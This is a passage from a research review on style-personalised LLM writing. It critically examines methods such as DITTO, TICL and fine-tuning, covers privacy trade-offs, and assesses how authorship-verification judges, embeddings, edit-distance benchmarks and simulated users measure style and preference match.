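*Reflective Personalization Optimization* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also rewrites a finished answer, but uses one editor for all users. A commercial model first answers without any information about the user. A second model, whose weights the researchers control, then revises the answer using a few of the user's past texts. This editor needs training on many other people's data, but not on each new user's, and the first model's weights can stay private. Hao and colleagues report better results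 on LaMP than prompting and adapters, but they trained the editor with rewards such as ROUGE, which is also one of LaMP's metrics.

### Training on an author's complete works

With enough text, fine-tuning can produce a convincing imitation. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compares language models with writers who have graduate training in creative writing. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers with the same training saw a model's excerpt and a human's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style.

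When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. The reported odds ratio implies that they chose the machine's excerpt about 29 per cent of the time. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on each author's complete works, they chose its excerpts 74 per cent of the time for style and 58 per cent for quality. The human excerpts were also imitations, so these results do not compare the model with original authors such as Rushdie. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports a similar reversal among expert readers.

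The amount of training text made no clear difference across the 30 authors with fine-tuned models. Even the smallest training runs were large, so this result does not show that a few pages are enough. The median cost per author was $81 and the lowest was $25, which at the assumed prices would buy about 3.1 million and 0.9 million training tokens. Seven 500-word student essays contain fewer than 5,000 tokens. Providers may bill for each pass through a text, so the books could be shorter than these figures suggest, but they would still be far longer than the essays.

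GPT-4o's pretraining data also probably included a lot about these authors, and perhaps some of their books, whereas it included nothing about how an ordinary user writes to friends. The experiment is good evidence that training on one person's writing can override a model's generic voice, but it doesn't show how much of that effect a user could get from seven emails.

### Training time, long prompts and forgetting

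InMyStyle's adapters took between 10 and 68 minutes to train on a laptop's graphics processor, depending on the size of the model, and DITTO's training time was similar, at 15 minutes. That is a short time for one user, but a company with a million users would have to train and store a million adapters.

TICL needs no training, but the model has to generate and process more text. Four passes require 28 answers and 28 explanations, plus the tests on the validation texts. The finished prompt can also be long. Seven essays of 500 words are 3,500 words, and 28 failed answers of the same length would bring the total to 17,500 before any explanations. The model has to process all this every time the user wants an email, whereas an adapter adds nothing to the prompt. Providers can reduce the processing by caching, which means storing the processed prompt for reuse, and TICL may select an earlier,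 shorter version of the prompt.

Training an adapter can also make the model lose skills, as when DITTO training damaged Mistral's programming. Switching the adapter off for coding requests works well when each request is clearly either coding or writing. It is less clear what to do when a user asks for an email to a colleague that explains a bug and includes corrected code. The code may be wrong if the adapter is on, but the email will sound generic if it is off. A rewriting adapter might work better, because the base model could write the whole email and the adapter could then edit only the prose. InMyStyle's test on scientific paragraphs doesn't show whether this would work.

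### Where the private texts go

Few-shot prompting and TICL both send the user's texts to the provider when run on a commercial model. TICL also sends written explanations of what makes the user's style distinctive, which could help someone identify the user's anonymous writing elsewhere.

Removing identifying details first would protect the user, but it may also remove details the model uses to imitate them. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested this with the tweet histories of 250 people. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased a tweet by each person, using either their original history or a neutral version that left out personal details and cultural references and replaced slang with plain language. LLM judges chose the model's tweet over the person's own 49.7 per cent of the time with the original histories, but only 13.0 per cent with the neutral ones,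 although they found that the neutral histories kept 94.8 per cent of the original meaning.

Arefin and Hammad conclude that the features that make a text sound like its author also identify the author. That seems right for slang and punctuation. But they removed all the identifying features at once, so deleting names and family details while keeping the slang might weaken the imitation much less. The user could still be identified by their style.

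Training on the user's own computer avoids sending the texts anywhere. InMyStyle does everything locally, including the paraphrasing, and DITTO could do the same because Mistral's weights are public. But the model has to fit on the user's machine, and the user has to protect the adapter. Park and colleagues warn that adapters can encode private information from their training data. This risk seems especially high for DITTO, which trains on each demonstration more than a hundred times. Park and colleagues also criticise methods that build one person's adapter from other people's.

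A user who changes their mind about a text can delete it from the prompt, and the next answer will not draw on it. If the text was used to train an adapter, the user has to retrain it without the text and delete every copy of the old adapter.

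## Measuring whether a text reads like its supposed author

Researchers usually define style match in terms of authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. They check whether a test that can tell writers apart would attribute a generated text to the user. The test may be an LLM judge, a human reader or a style embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts by one author end up close together. A win rate for DITTO or TICL can't be more reliable than the test used to measure it.

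Forensic linguists use authorship verification when someone may have written in another person's name. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails as her to her family and friends for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists could tell that his had a different grammatical function from hers. A language model can make a similar mistake by copying a noticeable habit without using it as the author would.

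### LLM judges and their errors

GPT-4, the judge in DITTO's benchmark, picked the right human author in 81.8 per cent of the 950 comparisons Shaikh and colleagues used to test it. Each comparison offered texts by two students who had answered the same prompt. When the wrong option was instead a zero-shot text by GPT-4, the judge was right 98.8 per cent of the time, because GPT-4's generic voice is easy to recognize. In the main benchmark, both options often imitate the same student, so the judge's accuracy there could be lower than either figure.

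Random errors by the judge pull win rates towards 50 per cent. Suppose one method's text is closer to the author's in 70 per cent of comparisons, and the judge errs 18.2 per cent of the time whichever text is closer. The measured win rate is then $0.7 \times 0.818 + 0.3 \times 0.182$, or about 63 per cent. Such errors would make DITTO's lead look smaller than it is. A consistent bias is more worrying because it can create a lead where none exists.

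One such bias is that a judge may score its own outputs too highly. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 probably scores machine-like text too highly. They used an older version of GPT-4 because they noticed that the Turbo versions favoured their own outputs more. The 98.8 per cent result shows that this bias doesn't hide an obvious difference in style, though it could still change the result of a close comparison. In DITTO's benchmark it would help the GPT-4 baselines, so it can't explain DITTO's lead over them. In the TICL study, GPT-4o was the judge and may have favoured its own texts, but Claude's texts still scored higher.

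A judge may also favour whichever option it reads first, so Shaikh and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge always picked the first option, each method would get one win and one loss. Swapping the order therefore removes the advantage of being read first, but a comparison decided by order still doesn't measure style.

The third problem is topic leakage, where a judge recognises the subject instead of the writer. A journalist who covers banks will probably write about banks again, so a judge could match two articles by subject alone. The student corpus, CMCC, mostly avoids this because several students answered each prompt. The news corpus, CCAT, has no shared prompts, so for the wrong option Cho and colleagues used the article by another journalist that was most similar in vocabulary to the author's examples. Across all the journalists, their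 judge's accuracy fell from 90.1 to 80.5 per cent because the wrong options were harder to rule out by subject.

Cho and colleagues also improved the judge. On the student texts, GPT-4o was right 76.1 per cent of the time when it saw one example of the author's writing, and 78.1 per cent when it also had to explain its choice. Three examples raised this to 82.6 per cent and five to 89.5 per cent. The smaller GPT-4o mini reached only 68.2 per cent with five examples.

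For their main tests, Cho and colleagues kept ten easily recognised authors from each corpus, and the judge's accuracy on these was about 97 per cent. Among the students, its accuracy averaged 96.6 per cent for the ten they kept and 81.6 per cent for the nine they dropped, with a low of 64 per cent for one of the nine. The 97 per cent figure also slightly overstates the judge's accuracy on the authors they kept, because they used the same results to pick those authors.

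They suspect that the judge did badly on some authors because their style varies from text to text. If so, the TICL results apply to people who write in a steady, recognisable way. The judge's score might be much less reliable for someone who writes very differently to friends than to colleagues.

### Human readers on the same test

Three people took Cho and colleagues' test on 100 comparisons of student texts and were right 85.4 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers take this as further evidence that models judge style more reliably than untrained people. But the human figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The human readers also did better than GPT-4o did when given three examples, and much better than GPT-4o mini.

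Fatigue is a bigger practical problem. Cho and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the news articles because the longer texts overwhelmed readers. These readers also didn't know the students. A friend who has received someone's emails for years knows that person's habits far better, but is also less likely to be looking for a forgery. Starbuck's emails fooled some of their recipients.

### Scores against the author's real text

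A win rate between two methods doesn't show how closely either imitates the author, since both may do it poorly. Asking the judge for a score instead of a choice doesn't solve this. When GPT-4o rated single texts from 1 to 5 for similarity to the author's examples, it gave most texts the same rating. Its accuracy was 55 per cent on the student texts and 20 per cent on the news articles, with ties counted as errors.

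It is better to compare the generated text with the author's own answer to the test prompt. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Cho and colleagues' judge preferred the generated text to the author's.

| Model and method | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DITTO | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 31.0 | 28.0 |
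| Claude 3 Sonnet, zero-shot | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 54.5 | 57.0 |

A win rate of exactly 50 per cent is a sign that the judge can't tell the generated texts from the author's, but Cho and colleagues interpret any higher rate the same way. A judge that preferred the imitation 85 per cent of the time would be detecting a difference but getting wrong which text was real. This could happen if the model exaggerates the author's habits, or if its text is closer to the average of the five examples than the author's next text is.

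An average near 50 per cent can also hide large differences between authors. With TICL, Claude beat the real text in 15 per cent of comparisons for one student and 85 per cent for another. These figures are noisy because there were only three real texts per student, but both are far from 50. The paper reports an average of 54.5 per cent, but Claude's win rates for the ten students average 60. Either way, Claude's imitations often convince this judge, but the result doesn't show that they are indistinguishable from each student's writing. The news result is even weaker evidence, because Claude may have seen some of the articles in training.

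### What a style embedding measures

LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training moves vectors for texts by the same author closer together and vectors for texts by different authors further apart. The version that matters here learned from posts by a million Reddit users. To compare two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$, researchers use the cosine distance

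$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

To interpret the distance between two texts, we need to know how far apart texts by the same person and texts by different people usually are. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) measured this on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. Each person's reviews were about different product categories, so the test couldn't match them by subject. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The cut-off that best separated the two groups was 0.265. A generated review counts as a successful imitation if it is closer than that to the person's own reviews.

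LUAR separates these reviewers well. Given one random pair of reviews by the same author and one by different authors, the same-author pair is closer 96 per cent of the time. Judging each pair against a single cut-off produces more errors. The two average distances are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so if the distances are roughly normal, about one pair in ten falls on the wrong side of the cut-off. The test will therefore sometimes accept a stranger's review or reject one the person wrote.

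The choice of embedding also matters. Gupta and Ishihara compared six, and Style Embeddings, a model designed to ignore content, came last. When Cho and colleagues tried it in place of their judge, it picked the right student 78.5 per cent of the time and the right journalist 63.6 per cent, well below GPT-4o.

### Six models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then asked six commercial models from late 2025 to imitate 100 of the reviewers. Each model read three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new review in a different product category. It did this once with a simple prompt to learn the style, and once with a longer prompt that listed features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary and told it not to copy any sentences or phrases. The researchers repeated both versions with three other reviews by each person, so each model wrote 400 reviews.

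| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, longer prompt | Reviews within the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 1.5% |

The paper ranks GPT 5.2 Pro third, with an overall distance of 0.435. That figure can't be right, because it is lower than the model's score with either prompt. The two scores average 0.458, which puts GPT 5.2 Pro behind GPT 5.2.

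Only Gemini's writing was clearly closer to the reviewers' own than a random stranger's would be. Its average distance of 0.300 puts it about 40 per cent of the way from a stranger (0.371) to the same author (0.197). That figure is generous, because the 100 reviewers were the most consistent of the 2,144, and their own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. Using 0.131 as the same-author distance lowers the figure to about 30 per cent.

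The other five models did no better than a stranger's reviews would, and four of them did much worse. Claude's success rate of 2.5 per cent is probably lower than the rate at which the cut-off accepts reviews by random other people, so a model that wrote like an ordinary customer but had learned nothing about the reviewer would have scored better. These distances therefore reflect a failure to sound like a human reviewer at all, as well as a failure to sound like this one.

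Gupta and Ishihara's next experiment supports this. They trained classifiers to identify the writer of each review, either a person or one of the six models. The classifiers were right about 87 per cent of the time and recognised over 95 per cent of the human reviews. Simple word counts worked as well as LUAR.

Some of the cues may be trivial. The list of the 20 most useful words contains "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, most likely because the word counts treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters and the sources differed in which they used. If so, part of what separates human reviews from machine ones is typography, which a user could change with a single search and replace.

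### Copying and imitation

Gemini succeeded because it copied from the examples. With the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched one in the examples, or almost four per review. The longer prompt banned copying, but the number only fell to 690. Gemini also lightly edited other sentences. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

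Gupta and Ishihara measured such near-copies by counting shared three-word sequences. These two sentences contain ten different sequences and share five of them, such as "is the hard", which gives a score of 0.5. For each reviewer, Gupta and Ishihara took the highest score between any sentence in the new review and any in the examples. Gemini's average was above 0.9, so for nearly every reviewer it had reproduced at least one sentence almost word for word.

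People repeat themselves too, so the researchers compared each person's two sets of reviews with each other. They found 58 exact matches in total and an average highest score of 0.33. Gemini copied far more than any reviewer did. Deleting the copied sentences and measuring the distance again would be a direct test of how much style it had learned.

The other models had the opposite problem and scored lower than the reviewers did, with GPT 5.2 at about 0.15. The longer prompt may have made this worse in some cases, since it cut GPT 5.2 Pro's exact matches from 13 to 1 and Grok's from 38 to 2. Gupta and Ishihara suggest the low overlap may mean these models learned the style without copying. But if a reviewer ends most reviews with the same phrase, a model that has learned the style should sometimes use it, and a ban on reusing phrases forbids that.

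When a model helps someone write email, repeating the user's usual sign-off is good imitation, but repeating a sentence from an old email can carry over an old fact or promise. Both make the new text more similar to the examples, so a LUAR score can't distinguish them. The overlap check would also be useful for DITTO, because a model trained on a few demonstrations could easily learn to repeat parts of them.

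### Consistent writers are easier to imitate

The imitations came closest to a person's own reviews when those reviews resembled each other. Gupta and Ishihara measured how scattered each person's reviews were and how far the imitations were from them. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and Grok. For DeepSeek it was 0.23, just short of statistical significance. How much a person's style differed from other people's made no reliable difference to how close the imitations came.

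Part of this correlation comes from the geometry. Scale every vector to length one, and let $c$ be the average of the vectors for a person's reviews. The average distance from an imitation to those reviews is

$$1 - \lVert c \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the imitation and $c$. Scattered reviews partly cancel out in the average, which makes $c$ shorter and the distance larger, even if the imitation points in the right direction. But if the reported distances are averages of this kind, the effect adds less than 0.02 to Gemini's distance between the most and the least consistent of the 100 people. Gemini's distances vary by much more than that, so most of the correlation must have another cause.

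This is probably because three similar reviews show a model the style more clearly than three different ones. Shaikh and colleagues likewise found that DITTO tended to outperform prompting by more when an author's demonstrations were alike. Ordinary users are therefore probably harder to imitate than the people in this experiment, who were the most consistent 5 per cent of those eligible.

### Six verification methods against GPT-4o

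Zeng and Nini tested imitation with methods that forensic linguists might use. They gave GPT-4o examples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in that style. The texts were tweets, text and chat messages, and emails by Enron employees. Within each genre, GPT-4o always rewrote the same source text, so differences in subject couldn't affect the comparison between target authors.

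Three of the six verification methods, including LUAR, were neural networks. The other three used statistics such as how many short character sequences two texts share. To prevent topic leakage in the statistical methods, Zeng and Nini first replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels. This left mainly grammar, punctuation and small words such as "of" and "the".

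Each method's score $s$ became a log-likelihood ratio,

$$\log \frac{p(s \mid \text{same author})}{p(s \mid \text{different authors})}.$$

If a score is ten times as likely for texts by different authors as for texts by the same author, the ratio is one tenth and its logarithm is negative. A logarithm near zero means the score doesn't help decide whether the texts have the same author.

Nearly all the values were negative, so the methods generally rejected GPT-4o's imitations, though one of the neural networks, AdHominem, gave mostly inconclusive results. The prompt made little difference. The most elaborate one had GPT-4o propose three plans, vote for one, write five drafts and vote again, and it worked no better overall than a one-sentence instruction.

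LUAR rejected the imitations more reliably than it rejected real texts by other people. On the Enron emails, its rate of correct rejection was 69 per cent higher for imitations, in relative terms. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, LUAR rejected at most 59 per cent of the real emails by other people and accepted the rest as the target author's. LUAR did well on Amazon reviews, but it seems a poor test of authorship for business emails.

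Zeng and Nini think that LUAR may partly be detecting machine-written text. In all three genres, GPT-4o's texts were less repetitive and had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' texts. People reuse favourite words and constructions, so a text without such repetition looks unlike any particular person's. Zeng and Nini left GPT-4o's temperature at its default value, and a lower one might have made the texts more repetitive.

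### Why the studies disagree

Zeng and Nini's methods rejected even imitations of email, a genre that Wang and colleagues had found models imitated fairly well. In both studies, informal writing was harder to imitate; Zeng and Nini's methods rejected imitation tweets with the most confidence and imitation emails with the least. The studies differ mainly in their tests. As Zeng and Nini point out, Wang and colleagues used their own neural verification model, which may accept imitations that established methods reject. The task could also matter, because a rewritten text may keep some of the original author's phrasing.

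The results for Claude are harder to reconcile. With a plain few-shot prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet beat the students' real texts in 43.5 per cent of comparisons, but only 2.5 per cent of the newer Claude Opus 4.5's reviews passed the LUAR cut-off. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at imitation. Genre and the number of examples (seven in one study, three in the other) may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the different tests. Cho and colleagues' judge checks features such as punctuation and voice, which their prompts also tell the model to match. LUAR scores can also reflect patterns that the prompt doesn't mention, including signs of machine writing that the judge may miss.

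Improving one score may therefore not improve another. Cho and colleagues also tried OPRO, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions, and set it to maximise similarity according to Style Embeddings. Their GPT-4o judge never preferred the resulting texts to the author's real ones, with either model, on either corpus. OPRO's final prompt contained no examples of the author's writing, which probably explains much of this failure, but the embedding score had not adequately predicted it.

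All these experiments used fairly simple prompts, and other researchers report that more deliberate attempts can fool some verification systems. A text that LUAR classifies as machine-written may still be acceptable to someone who only wants emails in their own voice, if it sounds right to the people who read it. Stock phrases are more of a problem, because readers notice them too.

The tests are also least reliable for users who supply only a few demonstrations, the people these methods are meant to help. Gupta and Ishihara set their cut-off using reviews of about 700 words. Zeng and Nini required at least 1,000 tokens from each writer of text messages so that the tests had enough text. The participants in DITTO's user study supplied four emails each. If those emails are short, all four together may fall below 1,000 tokens, with none left over to compare with the model's output.

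## Measuring whether the user wanted that text

A text's wish match is how well it fits what the user wanted. This depends on the recipient and the occasion as well as the writer, so comparing the text with the user's old texts isn't enough to determine it. In some cases, a closer style match makes the wish match worse.

Suppose a second-language writer supplies four emails with missing articles and a few odd prepositions. These errors help identify the writer, so a model that reproduces them will probably score better on style match, even though the writer may want a model in order to get rid of them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when people edited machine-written drafts, where nonstandard edits, some of them probably typos, brought the drafts closer to the person's own writing as measured by LUAR. Correct English that loses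 the writer's directness or jokes would also be a poor wish match.

A terse writer who has to send condolences may have given the model only two-line replies about meetings as demonstrations. A two-line condolence in the same style could seem cold, but the writer may not want three paragraphs of comfort either. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, which included eulogies and condolence letters, people edited the drafts in opposite directions. One person changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added stock phrases such as "She will forever be a part of our lives".

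Some users dislike their own old emails, perhaps because they apologise too much in them. DITTO would train a model to prefer those emails to its own less apologetic ones. Users could avoid this by supplying only texts they are happy with, but someone who exports a folder of sent mail hasn't checked each email. Editing the emails first would help, though it takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

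### Choices, edits and stated preferences

The most direct way to measure whether a user wanted a text is to have them choose blind between texts written for their own task, as in DITTO's user study. Their choice can reflect preferences they couldn't have put into words. But choosing takes the user's time, and one text wins even when the user would send neither.

Researchers can instead measure how much the user edits a draft, since editing is the work that personalisation should reduce. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. It counts each of these edits equally, regardless of importance. Correcting the day of a funeral in a letter is one substitution if the units are words, but the letter is useless without it. Deleting an unnecessary paragraph might count as a hundred deletions but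 take only a second. A user in a hurry may also leave a poor draft unedited, which gives the draft a perfect score.

Gröner and Chiou asked people to rate how appropriate a model's summary was for an assigned audience, and then to edit it. The ratings and the edit distance correlated at only −0.32, so the amount of editing accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

A third measure is agreement with stated preferences, such as "use emojis" or "be sharply critical". A judge checks the text against each one. This takes little effort and identifies what is wrong with a text, but it relies on the list being right for the task. If the terse writer had listed "be brief", a cold two-line condolence letter would satisfy that item.

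### Edit distance in PRELUDE

In PRELUDE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, an assistant summarises articles or turns notes into emails for a user with hidden preferences. A language model plays the user. If the user finds the draft satisfactory, the assistant receives no penalty. Otherwise the user edits the draft, and the penalty is the edit distance. The assistant tries to infer the preferences from the edits.

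Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tested whether a low penalty means that the assistant has the right preferences. They gave assistants every possible subset of a user's true preferences, from none to all, and ran each assistant five times. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.43 with the accuracy of the preferences. A negative correlation is expected, since better preferences should mean fewer edits, but this one explains only about 18 per cent of the variation. For emails alone the correlation was −0.26.

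Part of the problem is that PRELUDE's accuracy measure counts a description as correct if it is closer to the user's true preferences than to any other set in the benchmark, so a half-complete description can score as well as a complete one. Edit distance is also noisy, because a model can write very different texts from the same preferences. And because the user makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to edit, a draft that meets 65 per cent of the preferences may get an edit distance of zero, just like a perfect draft.

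Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also object that editing pulls the user towards the draft. Someone who would have written three blunt sentences might cut a draft from four paragraphs to two and stop there. The assistant could then infer that the user likes two-paragraph emails.

The user in PRELUDE is a model, but the study by Baumler and colleagues found that drafts strongly influence what people write too. Its 81 participants wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing drafts from OpenAI's o4-mini. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own styles, but by LUAR's measure the edited texts remained much closer to machine-written text than to what the same people wrote alone. They were also closer to other participants' edited texts than to the participant's own unaided writing. The unaided texts were for different tasks, which probably makes the gap look larger than it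 is.

### PLUME and the per-component score

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' proposed replacement, PLUME, keeps the same kinds of task but has the user and the assistant write separately. This prevents the assistant's draft from influencing the user, but it makes edit distance nearly useless, because two writers with the same preferences will still produce different emails. When the researchers tried PRELUDE without editing, the correlation between edit distance and accuracy weakened from −0.43 to −0.09.

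PLUME therefore scores the assistant's text directly against the user's true preferences. GPT-4o rates how well the text matches each component of those preferences on a five-step scale, from −2 for a clear contradiction to +2 for a clear match. The score is the average of these ratings. An assistant that knew nothing about the user averaged −1.00, and one that knew all the true preferences averaged 1.83. PLUME also replaces PRELUDE's accuracy measure with a GPT-4o rating, from 0 to 4, of how similar the assistant's inferred profile is to the true preferences.

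The table shows how well each measure of the writing correlates with each measure of the profile.

| Measure of the writing | PRELUDE, accuracy | PRELUDE, similarity | PLUME, accuracy | PLUME, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Per-component score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The correlation of 0.73 is much stronger than PRELUDE's −0.43, but the new per-component score doesn't fully explain the improvement. On PRELUDE, that score does no better than edit distance. The strong correlation appears only when the score is combined with PLUME's preference sets and similarity rating.

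The test may also have been too easy. If the researchers built the PLUME assistants in the same way as the PRELUDE ones, each assistant knew some of the true preferences and had no false ones. A longer description would then be a more complete one, and length alone correlated at 0.71 with the per-component score. The test would then show that the score rises as the assistant learns more of the true preferences, but not that it falls when a profile contains mistakes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics have difficulty detecting irrelevant preferences. GPT-4o also plays the user and makes both ratings, so the two ratings may share errors.

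Unlike PRELUDE's preferences, PLUME's were chosen so that a model wouldn't satisfy them by default. In PRELUDE, some version of "short" appeared in four of the five preference sets for summaries, and "clear" describes how most models tend to write anyway. Knowing all the preferences raised the per-component score by only about 0.6 on PRELUDE's emails, compared with about 2.9 on PLUME's. The larger range makes it easier to tell methods apart, but PLUME leaves out users who just want clear, short emails. Those users are probably more common than people who want summaries in the style of an old radio broadcast.

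A more basic limitation is that PLUME's user writes every example by following a list of preferences, so the examples always reflect what the user wants. The benchmark therefore can't represent the second-language writer, the terse writer or the person who dislikes their old emails. A human check with 16 people doesn't address this, because they compared texts written for four of the benchmark's preference sets rather than for their own tasks.

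### When a model plays the user

Gröner and Chiou tested whether simulated users lead to the same conclusions as people. GPT-4o wrote summaries of 20 Wikipedia articles and played the users who edited those summaries. Each user had one of four audiences in mind, such as children watching television or busy managers. One system didn't personalise its summaries. Another received the last five pairs of original and edited summaries in its prompt, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences. Running each combination of article, audience and system three times produced 720 summaries.

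Both personalised systems had better BERTScores than the unpersonalised one after a single edit, then stopped improving. BERTScore estimates how similar the original and edited summaries are in meaning. In this simulation, it was almost interchangeable with edit distance, with a correlation of −0.99.

The human experiment used ten of the articles and two of the audiences. Of 76 people recruited, 64 finished. The researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, so 30 remained, with 8 to 13 using each system. Giving the model examples of edits did not significantly improve the summaries from first to last. The running list did significantly improve them, but everyone in that group appeared to be mostly cutting sentences, and the researchers suspect fatigue. They conclude that neither method helped people, which contradicts the simulation.

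That conclusion is too strong for such small groups, because a test with 13 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. The exclusions are a concern too, since someone might leave the first summary unchanged because it was good. But restoring those 16 people didn't change the pattern.

The edited texts are better evidence that the simulated users were unrealistic. For the children's audience, people's versions averaged 87.6 tokens and GPT-4o's averaged 157.3. GPT-4o's versions were also easier to read, scoring 76.8 on a standard readability scale against 63.6 for people's. People often just deleted sentences, while GPT-4o tended to rewrite even acceptable summaries unless the researchers first asked it whether they needed editing. Gröner and Chiou suggest that GPT-4o's style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Their participants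 wrote for an assigned audience rather than in their own style, but tired or hurried users would probably edit their own emails similarly.

A benchmark with a simulated user may therefore exaggerate how quickly a method learns what someone wants. It can still help researchers discard weak methods at little expense, as Gröner and Chiou did when they used their simulation to plan the human experiment. But a lead on PLUME needs to be confirmed with people choosing texts for their own tasks.

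Studies of other tasks give similar reasons for caution. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges tried to predict whether real users were satisfied with personalised research reports, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human customers on retail tasks. Tests with simulated customers underestimated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, who may also be among the people a model's default voice serves worst.

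Researchers could check each simulated user against the person it simulates. *PRISM-X* (2026) pairs each human participant with a GPT-4o simulation built from that person's demographics and description of their values. The simulated user ranks four models after either reading the human's conversations or holding its own. A benchmark for personal writing could use the same design to find out which users' choices a model can predict.

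### Whether people feel that the text is theirs

A user might want a text to feel like their own as well as do its job. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured this sense of ownership on a seven-point scale. Their 176 participants wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with sentence suggestions from GPT-4o. Participants rated their ownership about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. Some of this difference may come from the kind of text, since nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter alone.

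Half the participants also gave the system a sample of their writing. GPT-4o extracted five features of their style from it and used them in its suggestions. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, and they used about five percentage points more AI text, but the quality ratings didn't change. The other half supplied no sample, so the increase in ownership might have come just from believing that the suggestions were based on their style.

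An older experiment, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), controlled for that belief by telling all 30 participants that they would use a personalised model. Each participant provided 18 short answers and five existing texts, but only half received postcards from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on their own texts. The researchers found no effect of real personalisation on ownership. The data favoured no difference by about 2.4 to one, which is weak evidence, and GPT-3 is far behind current models. The tasks also differed, because these participants received finished postcards and could change at most 30 words, while those in the study by Zhang and colleagues wrote about 70 per cent of the text themselves.

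Effort seems to matter as well as style. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) found that people felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts. It also notes that ownership was the lowest-scoring measure for GhostWriter, a tool that lets writers refine their style preferences. Writing several demonstrations might therefore increase a user's sense of ownership even if the model learned little from them.

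Whether people put their name to a text is a poor measure of their sense of ownership. In the postcard experiment, for each type of AI-generated postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants credited the AI, although most felt the text belonged to it. Someone can likewise send an AI-written email because it is good enough, without feeling they wrote it.

There is also some evidence that people like help in their own style when they don't know they are getting it. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), writers tried a personalised assistant and an ordinary one, and learned only afterwards that one was based on a sample of their own writing. Most preferred the personalised assistant, though they expected personalisation to have drawbacks.

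But a text can feel personal without a close style match. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as their unaided writing, although LUAR measured a weaker match. Their ratings and LUAR's had a correlation of only 0.24. Asked how they would write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 preferred editing a model's draft, 20 preferred writing alone and 3 would use the draft unchanged. They may have overlooked the remaining signs of machine writing, or noticed them and not minded. Their texts contained invented details and were never sent, so the study can't show whether a grieving friend would have minded. The tasks were also ones in which participants cared about their personal style, so the results are of little use for predicting the preferences of people who would rather not sound like themselves.

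## Turning example texts into a written preference profile

A preference profile describes in ordinary language what a user prefers. A model infers it from the user's texts and reads it as part of the prompt whenever it writes for that user. A profile might include lines such as "leave out greetings" or "put the request first". Few-shot prompting shows the model the texts themselves, so the model has to work out each time what they have in common. An adapter stores the result of training as numbers, often millions of them, that nobody can interpret. The user can read a profile, correct it and take it to another model. Someone whose old emails apologise too much could delete the line about apologising, and a terse writer who has to send condolences could add that such letters should be warmer.

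### Learning a profile from edits

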